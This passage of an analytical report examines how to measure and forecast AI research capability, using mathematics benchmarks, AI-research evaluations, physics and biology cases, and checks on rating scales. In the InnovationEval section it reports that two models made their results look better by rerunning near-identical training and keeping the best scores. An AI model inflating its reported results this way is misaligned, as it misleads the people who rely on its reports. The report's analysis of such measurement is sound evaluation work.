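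Wrong price assumptions can change a model's score. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices before the test, so Adamczewski and Bloom used those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, so every attempt had run with a larger budget than they intended. They recalculated the costs and removed one success, a disproof of problem 1 that had actually cost $405. Problem 1 dates from 1931 and was probably the oldest Erdős problem still open. Without this correction, Astra would have scored three out of 68, or 4.4%. The record should include token counts (the amount of text a model reads and writes) as well as prices, because token counts stay the same when prices change.

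### Why 17 solved problems is not a score of 25%

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists solutions to 17 of the 68 problems as of October 29, 2026. Although that is 25% of the list, no model has scored 25%. The count includes solutions from the scored runs, Epoch AI's extra attempts and anyone else, human or machine, at any cost. Many came from OpenAI's October release.

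The 3% measures the capability of one model under fixed conditions. The 25% measures contribution, meaning the share of the list that the world has solved so far. It can never fall, and it can rise without any improvement in AI if more people try the problems or spend more money on them. A forecaster should follow the 25% figure to predict when all 68 problems will have solutions, and use the 3% figure to predict what the next model will do with $300 per problem.

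Solutions also make the test harder to reuse, because later models may learn them in training. Epoch AI suggests removing any problem that was solved before a model's training data ends, then comparing all models on the rest. Removing the 17 solved problems leaves 51 and reduces Astra's score to zero, because both problems it solved are among those removed. A later model that solved two of the 51 would have achieved more than Astra did with two of 68, since the problems solved first were probably easier. Forecasters should recalculate old scores on the reduced list before they extend a trend.

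### OpenAI's October release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, organised into 372 results (377 in a later count cited by Torres). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Having a figure for the number of problems attempted is an improvement on OpenAI's August release of ten solutions. OpenAI had said that each of those solutions cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out in *1st August 2026* that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

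The success rate depends on what counts as a success. OpenAI describes 63% of the results, or about 234, as full solutions. Another 27% solve special cases. The two rates are:

All results: 372 / 4,000 = 9.3%

Full solutions only: 234 / 4,000 = 5.9%

Both definitions are legitimate, but a forecaster who switched from the first to the second between years would see a drop of more than a third even though nothing had changed. Partial results should go in a separate column, because a special case can be anything from a routine example to most of the problem.

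Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results (about 156) came with complete Lean proofs, or 3.9% of the problems posed. This third rate is the safest minimum, but it partly measures how many proofs OpenAI had translated into Lean, and OpenAI said it would add more. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in frontier mathematics. Removing the three withdrawn results lowers the overall rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the rate depends far more on the choice of definition than on the errors.

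OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing used for the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. If each failed attempt used as much, the total is about 32 hours per result and 51 hours per full solution. The true totals may be higher, because a system often stops early when it succeeds and uses its whole budget when it fails.

An average can also hide the cost of the best results. One paper in the release proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a certain strip, which the Riemann hypothesis also implies. This was among the most important results before Alpöge's full proof in November, and OpenAI says it did not come from the standard procedure. A record should therefore give the cost of each result, especially the few that attract the most attention.

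Human input is harder to assess. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, but OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results. Without the text of a prompt, readers can't tell whether it contained just the problem or also suggested a method.

The mix of problems affects the rate too. According to Leech and colleagues, the release includes solutions to 90 of the 500 problems that ProofAtlas ranks as most important. That is 18%, about twice the overall rate of 9.3%, although one might expect important problems to be harder. OpenAI may have spent more effort on them, or the rest of the 4,000 may have included many technical questions that are hard but not famous. The total of 4,000 is not enough to settle this, but a list of every problem with its outcome would help.

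For the same reason, the 5.9% scored by OpenAI's internal model is not directly comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 3% on FrontierMath Erdős. The two models attempted different problems with different budgets, and only Astra had to write every proof in Lean. Other projects have also begun to report their attempts. *Bolzano* (2026), for example, describes four automated experiments on open questions from research papers, with 3,800 attempts in total. Such figures are most useful for following one project over time, provided it keeps choosing problems in the same way.

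### The Aletheia run on 700 Erdős problems

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of failures. It follows the answers from Google DeepMind's run of Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems, between December 2 and 9, 2025, through each stage of checking.

| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | 100% |
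| Answers that Aletheia's own checker passed | 212 | 30% |
| Answers that mathematicians could mark right or wrong | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct answers | 63 | 9.0% |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 | 1.9% |
| New solutions, full or partial | 4 | 0.6% |
| New solutions to the whole problem | 2 | 0.3% |

The success rate could be 9% or 0.3%, depending on the row. Feng and colleagues also give a rate of 6.5%, or 13 of the 200 gradable answers. That figure measures how far a reader could trust an answer that Aletheia's checker had passed. It isn't the rate at which Aletheia solved problems, because it leaves out the 488 problems on which the agent offered no answer.

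Fifty of the 63 technically correct answers addressed a misread or badly worded question. When a definition had more than one valid meaning, Aletheia tended to choose the one that made the problem easiest. In other cases, the website or Erdős himself had misstated the problem. Lean can't catch such mistakes, because it checks a proof only against the formal statement. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures about number sequences, warns that mistranslated statements are probably easier to settle than correct ones. Even a few in a large collection could therefore produce a disproportionate share of the successes.

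Deciding what counts as one problem is also difficult. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a run in which another AI agent attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and settled nine. The nine statements came from seven problems, and the agent had unambiguously solved only four. It had settled two of the three parts of the fifth problem, a variant of the sixth, and the seventh under two of the three possible readings of an unclear word. Researchers reporting such a run should specify whether they are counting statements, parts or whole problems, and use the same unit for attempts and successes.

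### Sorting new solutions from rediscoveries

Of Aletheia's 13 meaningful answers, five pointed to solutions already in the literature. In another four, the agent seems to have worked out its own solution, and people later found an earlier one. Feng and colleagues saw no sign of copying in the logs of its reasoning, but they could not rule out that the model had absorbed the earlier solution in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". The last four answers were new as far as anyone could tell, though two of them solved only part of a problem.

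A rediscovery is still some evidence of capability, because if the model had no access to the solution, finding it again is as hard as finding it for the first time. But it adds nothing new to mathematics, and the evidence is weaker because nobody can fully inspect what a model learned in training. A forecaster should put rediscoveries in a separate category instead of counting them as successes or failures.

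Searching the literature took Feng and colleagues longer than any other step. Their count of new solutions fell from nine to four as they and other experts found earlier work. None of the reductions came from a mathematical error. One problem from 1980 turned out to be nearly the same as a question on a 2012 selection test for China's International Mathematical Olympiad team.

An "open" label is weak evidence that nobody has solved a problem. On Bloom's site it means roughly that at least one mathematician has searched online for a solution and not found one. Over 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, 111 problems on the site went from open to solved, and some of those solutions were years old, according to Quanta Magazine. So a record should include who searched, where and when, and analysts should expect the count of new results from any recent year to fall as earlier solutions are found.

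*OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, handles such corrections sensibly. When a review found an existing answer to one problem, the project removed the problem and published the reason. It moved problems solved in 2026 to a separate list for testing whether AI can rediscover known results. It never reuses a problem's number, so readers can trace what happened to each one.

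*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, which introduced Aletheia, contains a biased comparison of the kind that records should help readers notice. Feng and colleagues gave the 13 problems Aletheia had solved to Gemini Deep Think, a simpler system built on the same model, and it solved eight using about twice the computing power. But they didn't test it on the other 687 problems, so it had no chance to solve any that Aletheia had missed. A fair comparison would give both systems the full list, or a random sample of it.

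### Levels of autonomy and interaction cards

Autonomy is the share of the ideas and decisions behind a result that came from the AI. Nobody can measure it as a percentage, so Google DeepMind's taxonomy, which also supplied the significance levels, sorts results into three classes:

- **H, primarily human:** people supplied the core mathematics, and the AI did minor work such as literature searches or routine proofs.
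- **C, collaboration:** people and AI both contributed something essential.
- **A, essentially autonomous:** the AI produced all the core mathematics, though people may have posed the question and edited the paper.

A result belongs in class H if a conversation with an AI leads a mathematician to a key idea that the AI did not state. Aletheia's calculation of eigenweights is in class A because people did nothing except ask for it, one family of cases at a time.

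Feng and colleagues support these grades with "Human-AI Interaction Cards", which list, in order, what people asked or did and what the AI returned, with a link to the full prompts and outputs. The card for a paper on independent sets (groups of points in a network with no direct links between them) shows that Gemini Deep Think first proved an inequality. The mathematicians then asked for a harder extension, and Aletheia returned an outline with the crucial ideas. The mathematicians worked out the details and found simpler proofs. The grade C alone would not show that the AI supplied the strategy and people did much of the technical work, the reverse of the usual arrangement.

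A second card shows how human help can raise a result's significance. Aletheia solved Erdős problem 1051 alone, and Feng and colleagues graded the solution A1, meaning autonomous but with minor novelty. Mathematicians then generalised it and asked Deep Think for a further generalisation. Deep Think proposed one without a rigorous proof, which the mathematicians extended and proved. The resulting paper is C2, meaning publishable research by people and AI together. A chart of significance alone would show AI advancing by a level, even though part of the advance came from the mathematicians.

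The classes have two weaknesses for forecasting. Class C is very wide, since it would include both a paper in which AI supplied one necessary lemma and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, to which Claude contributed far more. The classes also describe the finished result but not the work of finding it. All four of Aletheia's new Erdős solutions are in class A, yet people had to pick them out from 212 answers the agent had marked as potentially correct, most of which were wrong. The agent's part took a week, and the experts were still revising the list in February.

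A more useful record would list separately who chose the question, who had the main idea, who worked out the argument and who recognised that it was right. A system that can do all but the last still needs an expert to check every answer, which limits how much research it can produce.

### How Epoch AI changed its rule

Two results from August 2026 show how much the credit AI receives depends on the rule for assigning it. The first is a polynomial for the Mathieu group M23 that Huang and colleagues found with help from AI. Before the problem was solved, Epoch AI estimated on its *Inverse Galois* page that between five and ten mathematicians had made serious attempts and that an expert would need three to 12 months. One author said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI contributions. Another said that people had made some of the most important decisions.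 On August 11, Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by humans, because it credited AI with a solution only if the core ideas had unambiguously come from AI.

The second is a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half the places. It had been the smallest unknown case since 2005, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Alpöge announced the discovery on social media, crediting two other people and Claude. Nechita (2026) wrote in *New Hadamard matrices* that "humans have found a Hadamard matrix of order 668". On August 12, Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI, and said it would change the label if the team reported that people had contributed significantly to the core ideas.

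Epoch AI relied heavily on authors' accounts of their own work. This discourages disclosure, because a team that describes its human decisions in detail may lose an AI label it might have kept by saying little. Companies that sell AI have a reason to say little about human help, while mathematicians who worry about credit have a reason to emphasise their own part.

On September 16, Epoch AI introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems that AI was instrumental in solving but did not solve autonomously. It had seen several cases where people actively directed an AI and probably would not have succeeded without it. For analyses that allow only two labels, it recommends counting these cases as AI solutions. The table applies each rule to the two August results. Some entries are conditional because they depend on facts only the teams can supply.

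| Rule | M23 polynomial | Hadamard matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI in August | Human | AI (provisional) |
| Epoch AI from September 16, three labels | Human + AI, if AI was instrumental | AI, or human + AI if people directed the work |
| Epoch AI from September 16, two labels | AI, if AI was instrumental | AI |
| Google DeepMind's classes | C, if AI's part was essential | A or C |

If AI was instrumental in finding the M23 polynomial, that result moves from the human column to the AI column, and the number of AI solutions for these two problems rises from one to two, although the mathematics hasn't changed. A chart that applied each rule only from the date it took effect would make September look like a month of rapid progress.

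Neither two-label rule is clearly better. The August rule suits a forecaster who wants to know what AI can do alone, and the September rule suits one who wants to know which problems would probably have stayed open without AI. A database should therefore store the facts behind each label: the prompts, the authors' statements and the origin of the main idea. An analyst can then apply either rule to every result in the record, so that a change of rule shifts the whole trend instead of creating a false jump partway through.

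## Fields where no proof checker exists

Mathematicians can check a Lean proof by running a program, but researchers in other fields have no program that can certify a discovery. They rely instead on a score on a fixed metric, agreement with an answer that an expert has already worked out, reviewers' opinions, or a laboratory experiment. Each covers only part of what makes a result good science. A score shows that a method works under the test conditions, but not that it is new. Reviewers can judge whether a paper is new and interesting, but they seldom repeat the experiments. An experiment comes closest to proof, but it can take months or years, and other laboratories may fail to repeat it.

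Three 2026 tests of AI research show that AI can appear ahead of human researchers or far behind them, depending on the substitute for a proof checker.

### Three tests of AI research

TasteVal compares the computing time that a model and the best expert need to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 means reaching an expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. After each experiment, the model got a score on validation data, but Jaffe and Sherburn took the final score from separate test data that it never saw. Opus 5.5's runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. Multipliers often varied by orders of magnitude between tasks, so the average depends heavily on which eight tasks are in the test.

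Epoch AI's InnovationEval instead tests whether a model can invent a method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new method for the later stages of training a language model. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the baseline. The figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye counted only the permitted part of the method and compared scores after similar training times. Epoch AI put Fable 5's gain at 2%, which Owen and Bye treat as no improvement.

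Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Checking a Lean proof gives the same result every time, but training results vary by chance. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. In TasteVal, the strongest experts measured this random variation in their first experiment and later ignored any smaller gain, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

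In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used human judgement instead of a metric. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, a $3,000 budget for the model and additional money for GPUs. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for the conference, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

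The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and the reviewers found the agents' initial hypotheses similar to their own. But the agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests, and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. Their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again.

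| Test | Task | Human standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Improve a score that the model can check | Best of about three experts with the same resources | 2.3 times as efficient (Opus 5.5) |
| InnovationEval | Invent a training method | A successful published method | 15% of its gain (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 2% (Fable 5) |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Answer an open question in a paper | Acceptance at a leading conference | Two rejections (Opus 4.8) |

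### Why the three tests disagree

Part of the gap arises because Opus 5.5 was tested only in TasteVal. But Opus 4.8, which wrote both rejected papers, has a TasteVal multiplier of 0.84, which means it was nearly as efficient as the best experts at improving a score but still could not write an acceptable paper.

A more important difference is that TasteVal gives the model a metric to improve, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide what evidence would answer the question. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this matters by hiding the metric on four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison with experts is unfair to the models because the experts had known the metric. If Opus 5.5's multiplier fell by the same proportion as Opus 5.0's, it would be about 1.1, roughly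 level with the best experts.

TasteVal also doesn't require new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort 540 of the AI submissions by originality, and it put none in the top class, which required at least one component not found in the literature. The experts' submissions did not reach that class either. Of these, 20% tuned an existing recipe, 72% combined known components and 8% modified one. A multiplier above 1 therefore shows skill in using known methods, whereas InnovationEval requires an invention that neither people nor AI produced in TasteVal. Prime Intellect, an AI company, also found large differences between models but no fundamentally new method in its own autonomous research experiments.

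The human standards differ too. SDPO is an idea that worked, and the comparison leaves out everyone who looked for a better training method and failed. If one human project in ten did as well as SDPO and the other nine achieved nothing, the average project would achieve 10% of SDPO's gain, less than Sol's 15%. Nobody knows what share of human projects do that well, so the result doesn't mean that Sol is 15% as good as a human researcher.

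Kirgis and colleagues also set a demanding standard. Their reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. Bias is unlikely to explain scores as low as 1 and 2 out of 6, but two papers are a very small sample.

The results are compatible if AI is better than experts at improving a known score but worse at inventing a method or recognising what would make a good paper. Forecasters should record these abilities separately.

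### Whether an AI judge can recognise good research

Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*, automated the comparison with human papers. Their project, Scientist World, uses AI agents to turn 1,000 AI papers into tasks. The agents reproduce each paper's method, often at a smaller scale, then choose the metrics and set the rules. The score for a new method is

FNI = 100 × Σ wδ/(σb)

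For each metric, δ is the improvement over the paper's reproduced method, w is the metric's weight, and σ is the spread of results among a reference group of leading models. The constant b makes the group's average distance from zero equal 100. A score of 0 means the result matches the paper's.

Lu and colleagues tested AI systems on ten of the tasks. The systems beat the paper's method in 84% of attempts when they could start from it and in 74% when they had to design a method from scratch. Both figures are far higher than InnovationEval's 15%, but any improvement counts as a win, however small. Lu and colleagues also favoured papers that took little compute to reproduce, and building the median task took less than half a GPU-hour. A method designed for larger experiments may perform far below its best in a small one, while the AI system can tune its own method to the small version. With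 only ten tasks, the standard error of the 74% could be as high as 14 points if the systems tended to win or lose on the same tasks.

A language model then rated every attempt for creativity, engineering, rigour, significance and depth, without seeing its score. The ratings correlated at 0.89 with the models' scores, while computing time and the number of steps explained almost none of the variation. Lu and colleagues conclude that the winning models do better research rather than just working longer.

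The correlation between the ratings and the score doesn't validate the ratings, because their definitions overlap with the score. Significance means how far an attempt moved the metric, creativity includes whether the idea worked, and rigour includes whether the reported gain was real. A judge that reads the whole attempt can probably work out much of this without seeing the official score.

Suppose the overall rating is the average of five equally variable ratings, of which three repeat the score and two are unrelated to it and to each other. The overall rating's correlation with the score would be 3/√(3² + 2), or 0.90, even though the ratings added no information. The real ratings may add some, but a correlation of 0.89 can't show that they do.

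A fairer test would have the judge rate each idea before anyone ran the experiment, then check whether the ideas it rated highly were the ones that worked. Human experts would also have to rate significance in the usual sense, by how much a result matters to the field. A large gain on a metric nobody cares about would count as highly significant under Lu and colleagues' definition, but an expert would rate it low.

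### Choosing questions

In all of these tests, people or software chose the research question. Measuring how well AI chooses its own is harder, because a question has no result to check. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark relies on experienced AI safety researchers' preferences between research proposals. At first, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion between raters and the removal of low-confidence scores raised this to 68%.

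On the benchmark's 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the experts 60% of the time, with a standard error of five points. Anthropic estimates that a human researcher would agree 77% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, so the range between guessing and estimated human performance is only 27 points.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers in the same areas published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. This comparison is a good test of whether AI can predict what researchers will do next, but as a test of research ability it would give a low score to a brilliant idea that nobody else pursued.

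Political science provides some evidence from outside AI research. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly did not choose better questions.

### Physics problems with a known answer

Theoretical physicists can check a calculation against one that somebody has already done. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists in areas from fluid flow to gravitation. A typical problem would take a world expert a day or less without AI, and an expert in a neighbouring specialty considerably longer. Many adapt a published calculation to a new case, such as moving a black-hole problem from five dimensions to four. Chandra and colleagues asked for numerical answers that would be hard to guess, so that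 they could grade them automatically.

GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 answers right when it could search the internet, at an average cost of less than $3, and 46 without the internet. Graders first marked several correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors, which the model had found. Errors in the reference answers matter most near the top of a scale. If three of the 50 were wrong, a perfect system would score 94%, and a weaker system that repeated the experts' mistakes could score higher.

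Rechecking only the answers on which the expert and the AI disagree can miss errors they share, for example because both relied on the same faulty formula. Some contributors had used AI to help solve their problems, which makes shared errors more likely. The safest remedy is for a second expert to solve each problem independently before the test, although this would roughly double the expert time.

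Chandra and colleagues describe their problems as "turn-the-crank" research, which needs familiarity with current methods but no great originality. Physicists also have to construct theories, ask the right questions of them and turn those questions into calculations. A score of 98% measures only the ability to carry out those calculations. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which gives agents end-to-end research tasks, lists a mean cost of about $27 for GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting, roughly nine times the cost of a TheoPhysEval problem. The median was $15, so a few long attempts account for much of the spending.

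### Anthropic's CRISPR-like system

A new finding in biology has no reference answer, and experts may need years of laboratory work to learn how much it matters. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) describes one such case. On September 23, Anthropic announced that it had set up a molecular biology laboratory, where Claude agents read the literature and form hypotheses for human scientists to test. In 21 hours, a system of 950 agents had found a repeating DNA pattern around a known enzyme. Anthropic said nobody had described the pattern before and compared it to the one that led to the gene-editing technology CRISPR. In early October, the enzyme system's function was still unknown.

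One biologist replied that finding clusters of strange genes and repeats is often the easy part, in a post that the head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports another objection from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. He called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. According to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic said that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

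The table shows how a rater might grade the finding under each account, using Google DeepMind's significance levels and autonomy classes. Both were designed for mathematics, so the fit is approximate.

| | Anthropic's account | Critics' account |
|---|---|---|
| Significance now | Level 2: publishable | Level 1 or 2: an early and often easy step |
| Significance if the enzyme proves as useful as CRISPR | Level 4 | Level 4, but mainly for later work on its function |
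| Novelty of the finding | Not previously described | Already known to the Copenhagen team, but unpublished |
| Novelty of the method | Low: a database search, though by AI agents | Low |
| Autonomy | A: the agents found the pattern | C, if people guided the search |

The two accounts differ little on present significance, because neither identifies what the enzyme does. The comparison with CRISPR is about what the finding might become. Researchers noticed the CRISPR repeats in 1987, but only showed experimentally 20 years later that they help bacteria resist viruses. A panel in 1987 would have had no good reason to call them a breakthrough. Raters should grade the new system on what is known today and rate it again if the enzyme's function is discovered.

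The dispute over novelty matters more for measuring capability. No search of the published literature could have found the Copenhagen work. If Claude found the pattern independently, the result is still evidence of ability, as a rediscovered proof would be. It is much weaker evidence if people who already knew what to look for steered the agents. The full prompts and search logs would help settle which of these happened.

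### Hypotheses that nobody has tested

AI can now propose hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and surveyed more than 600 scientists. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. They also said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown and that they spent a lot of time checking AI output. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to physical experiments and validation. The survey relies on scientists' own estimates, and many of the researchers who ran it work for Google, which sells AI, though Google has no obvious commercial reason to report a growing backlog.

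A count of discoveries can miss AI progress when hypotheses arrive faster than a laboratory can test them. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 hypotheses a year and 10% are right, so it makes ten discoveries. If AI raises the number of new hypotheses from 100 to 200 a year, the laboratory still makes ten discoveries a year, and the backlog grows by 100 hypotheses a year. By the end of the third year, 300 are waiting. If the laboratory tests them in order, its discoveries in the fourth year come from hypotheses that AI proposed in the second, so the count measures an old system. The count would also double if the laboratory bought enough equipment to test twice as many hypotheses, even if AI stayed the same.

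Better judgement about which hypotheses to test would show up sooner than a larger number of ideas. Of the 200 hypotheses proposed each year, about 20 are right. An AI system that put all 20 in the first 100 tests would double the number of discoveries without any new equipment. The share of tested hypotheses that prove right is therefore a better measure of capability than the number of discoveries, provided that the method of choosing which ones to test stays the same each year.

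This measure requires many tests. Suppose one AI system's hypotheses are right 10% of the time and another's 20%, and a laboratory tests a random sample from each. With 50 tests per system, the difference would be only 1.4 standard errors. With 200 per system, it would be 2.8, but the tests would take the laboratory in the example four years. Until the results are in, a forecaster should record when the system proposed each hypothesis, whether anyone has tested it, and the result, and should count untested hypotheses as unknown instead of as failures.

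### What can be compared across fields

The percentages in these tests can't be compared because the tasks differ. GPT-6 Astra's 98% in physics is for day-long calculations and its 3% on FrontierMath Erdős is for open problems, so the two scores don't show that AI is better at physics than at mathematics. The 74% in Scientist World is for beating small reproductions of published methods. Counts of discoveries can't be compared across fields either, because Lean can check a proof in far less time than a biologist needs to find out what an enzyme does.

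Comparing AI with experts in the same field works better across fields. If AI and human researchers have the same resources, a multiplier like TasteVal's is a ratio scale for resources, though not for ability. The scarce resource will differ between fields, since it is computing time in AI research but might be the number of laboratory experiments in biology. The comparison also depends on which experts are chosen, so every field would need to recruit them in a similar way.

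Significance tiers can cover several fields if they are defined by who would want to know about a result, such as the typical researcher in a broad area. A major advance in physics and one in biology would then rank equally among their own specialists, but might not be equally valuable to science.

Forecasters can also compare which kinds of work AI does well in each field. In AI research and political science, AI did better at carrying out or designing a study than at inventing a method or choosing a question. The physics result fits this pattern, although TheoPhysEval did not test the choice of questions. This comparison doesn't need a common unit, but the results must have passed similar checks. AI researchers could repeat the training runs with different random seeds, a physicist could ask a colleague to redo the calculation independently, and a biologist could ask another laboratory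 to repeat the experiment.

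## Testing the scale and forecasting from it

Forecasters should test a scale before they extrapolate from it. One way is to check whether it agrees with a measure that other people built from different evidence. For research in general, the two most widely used measures are citations and expert ratings.

### Do citations and expert ratings agree?

The best evidence comes from the REF, the UK's expert assessment of university research. In *The Metric Tide*, a 2015 review for the UK government, Wilsdon and colleagues compared the experts' scores for individual papers with citations and other metrics. They found low agreement and advised against replacing the experts with metrics.

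*In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 87,739 articles from the next REF, using citation counts adjusted for field and year. The counts correlated positively with the experts' scores in all 34 fields, but the correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.5. No field had a citation count above which every article was excellent.

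Part of the disagreement comes from the experts themselves. If two panels' ratings correlate at 0.56, as in the earlier example based on NeurIPS, even a perfect measure of quality would correlate at only √0.56, or about 0.75, with one panel's ratings. If REF experts are about as consistent, a correlation of 0.5 is two-thirds of the maximum.

Citations and ratings agree much better about whole departments than about single papers. Traag and Waltman (2019), in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review in the UK REF*, found relatively good agreement between the two at the institutional level in physics, clinical medicine and public health. Averaging explains much of the improvement. A paper may get a harsh reviewer or a lucky burst of citations, but these accidents largely cancel out over many papers, while real differences between departments remain.

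Suppose the correlation for single papers is 0.3. Suppose also that differences between departments make up 10% of the variation in both measures, and that the measures agree perfectly about those differences. The correlation between departments' averages over n papers is then

r = (0.1 + 0.2/n) / (0.1 + 0.9/n)

This gives 0.3 for one paper, 0.63 for ten and 0.88 for 50, although neither measure has become more accurate for a single paper.

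Agreement between citations and ratings across departments can also be misleading. A large department has more citations and more top-rated papers than a small one, so the totals correlate even if its average paper is no better. A famous department may attract both citations and generous ratings because of its name. AI companies also differ in size and fame, so a forecaster should compare average results and hide the company's name from the raters.

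### Measures of AI that agree on order but not on level

Measures of AI can rank models in nearly the same order and still give different estimates of how much the models can do. For example, Ho and colleagues' ability values closely track METR's time horizons. But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

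The inferred and internal horizons would correlate perfectly even if every inferred horizon were exactly 33 times the internal one, so a correlation can't reveal such a gap. At one doubling every four months, a factor of 33 is about 20 months of progress. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, which means the two horizons are growing at different rates.

The two kinds of horizon cover different tasks, and work inside a company is messier than a benchmark, so both could be accurate for their own tasks. A forecaster should use the measure whose tasks most resemble the research in question. A high correlation between the two measures doesn't justify converting one into the other.

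### Rating old results again

A scale based on expert ratings also needs a check on whether the experts' standards have changed. Each year, the organisers can mix reference results from earlier years with the new ones and have the panel rate them all without seeing the old ratings.

Suppose a panel re-rates 40 reference results, leaving 24 in the same tier and moving 12 down and four up. The share of ratings repeated, 60%, measures the panel's reliability. The 12 to four split suggests that its standards have risen. If moves up and down were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 8% of the time, so the organisers should suspect a change but collect more ratings before correcting for it. This check uses only the direction of each move, so it works even though tiers are ordinal.

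The reference set should include both human and AI results. If the panel lowers its scores for both equally, its standards have probably risen. If it lowers only the scores for AI results, the raters may think less of a problem once a machine has solved it. In an interview with Epoch AI, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that looking at the finished proof may be the best way to judge a problem's difficulty. He added that this is dangerous when evaluating a model, because it invites people to change their standards afterward. Raters should therefore judge the importance of the statement before they see the proof.

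Litt also doubts that human solving time is a good measure of difficulty. Strong high school students have about an hour and a half for an olympiad problem, but he thinks many professional mathematicians would take longer. The students know that a limited set of techniques will work, while a researcher might try anything. If organisers time people on the reference problems every year, they need to recruit the same kind of people each time.

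### Predicting results that the scale has not seen

A scale should also predict results that its builders did not use. They can hide some of a model's results, estimate its ability from the rest, and predict the hidden passes and failures. They can then grade each prediction with the Brier score, (p − x)², where lower is better. Here p is the predicted probability of a pass, and x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

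Suppose a model passes eight of ten hidden tasks. If the scale had predicted an 80% chance of passing each task, its average score would be 0.16. Predicting 50% every time would score 0.25, and an overconfident 95% would score 0.18.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, applied a test of this kind to METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian let the data determine the relationship and got better predictions. Tasks that take humans about 30 minutes turn out to be barely harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small gain in ability could raise a model's time horizon from one end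 of the 2-to-30-minute range to the other and look like a burst of progress.

Forecasters also need to hold out results by date, because predicting a missing result from last year is easier than predicting next year's. Epoch AI fitted several trends, including a straight line and a hyperbola (which rises faster and faster), and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four metrics, including its own index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon.

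Good predictions don't prove that equal steps on a scale are equal gains in ability. If a scale exaggerates progress every year, a trend fitted to it will correctly predict next year's exaggerated value.

### How the choice of numbers can reverse a trend

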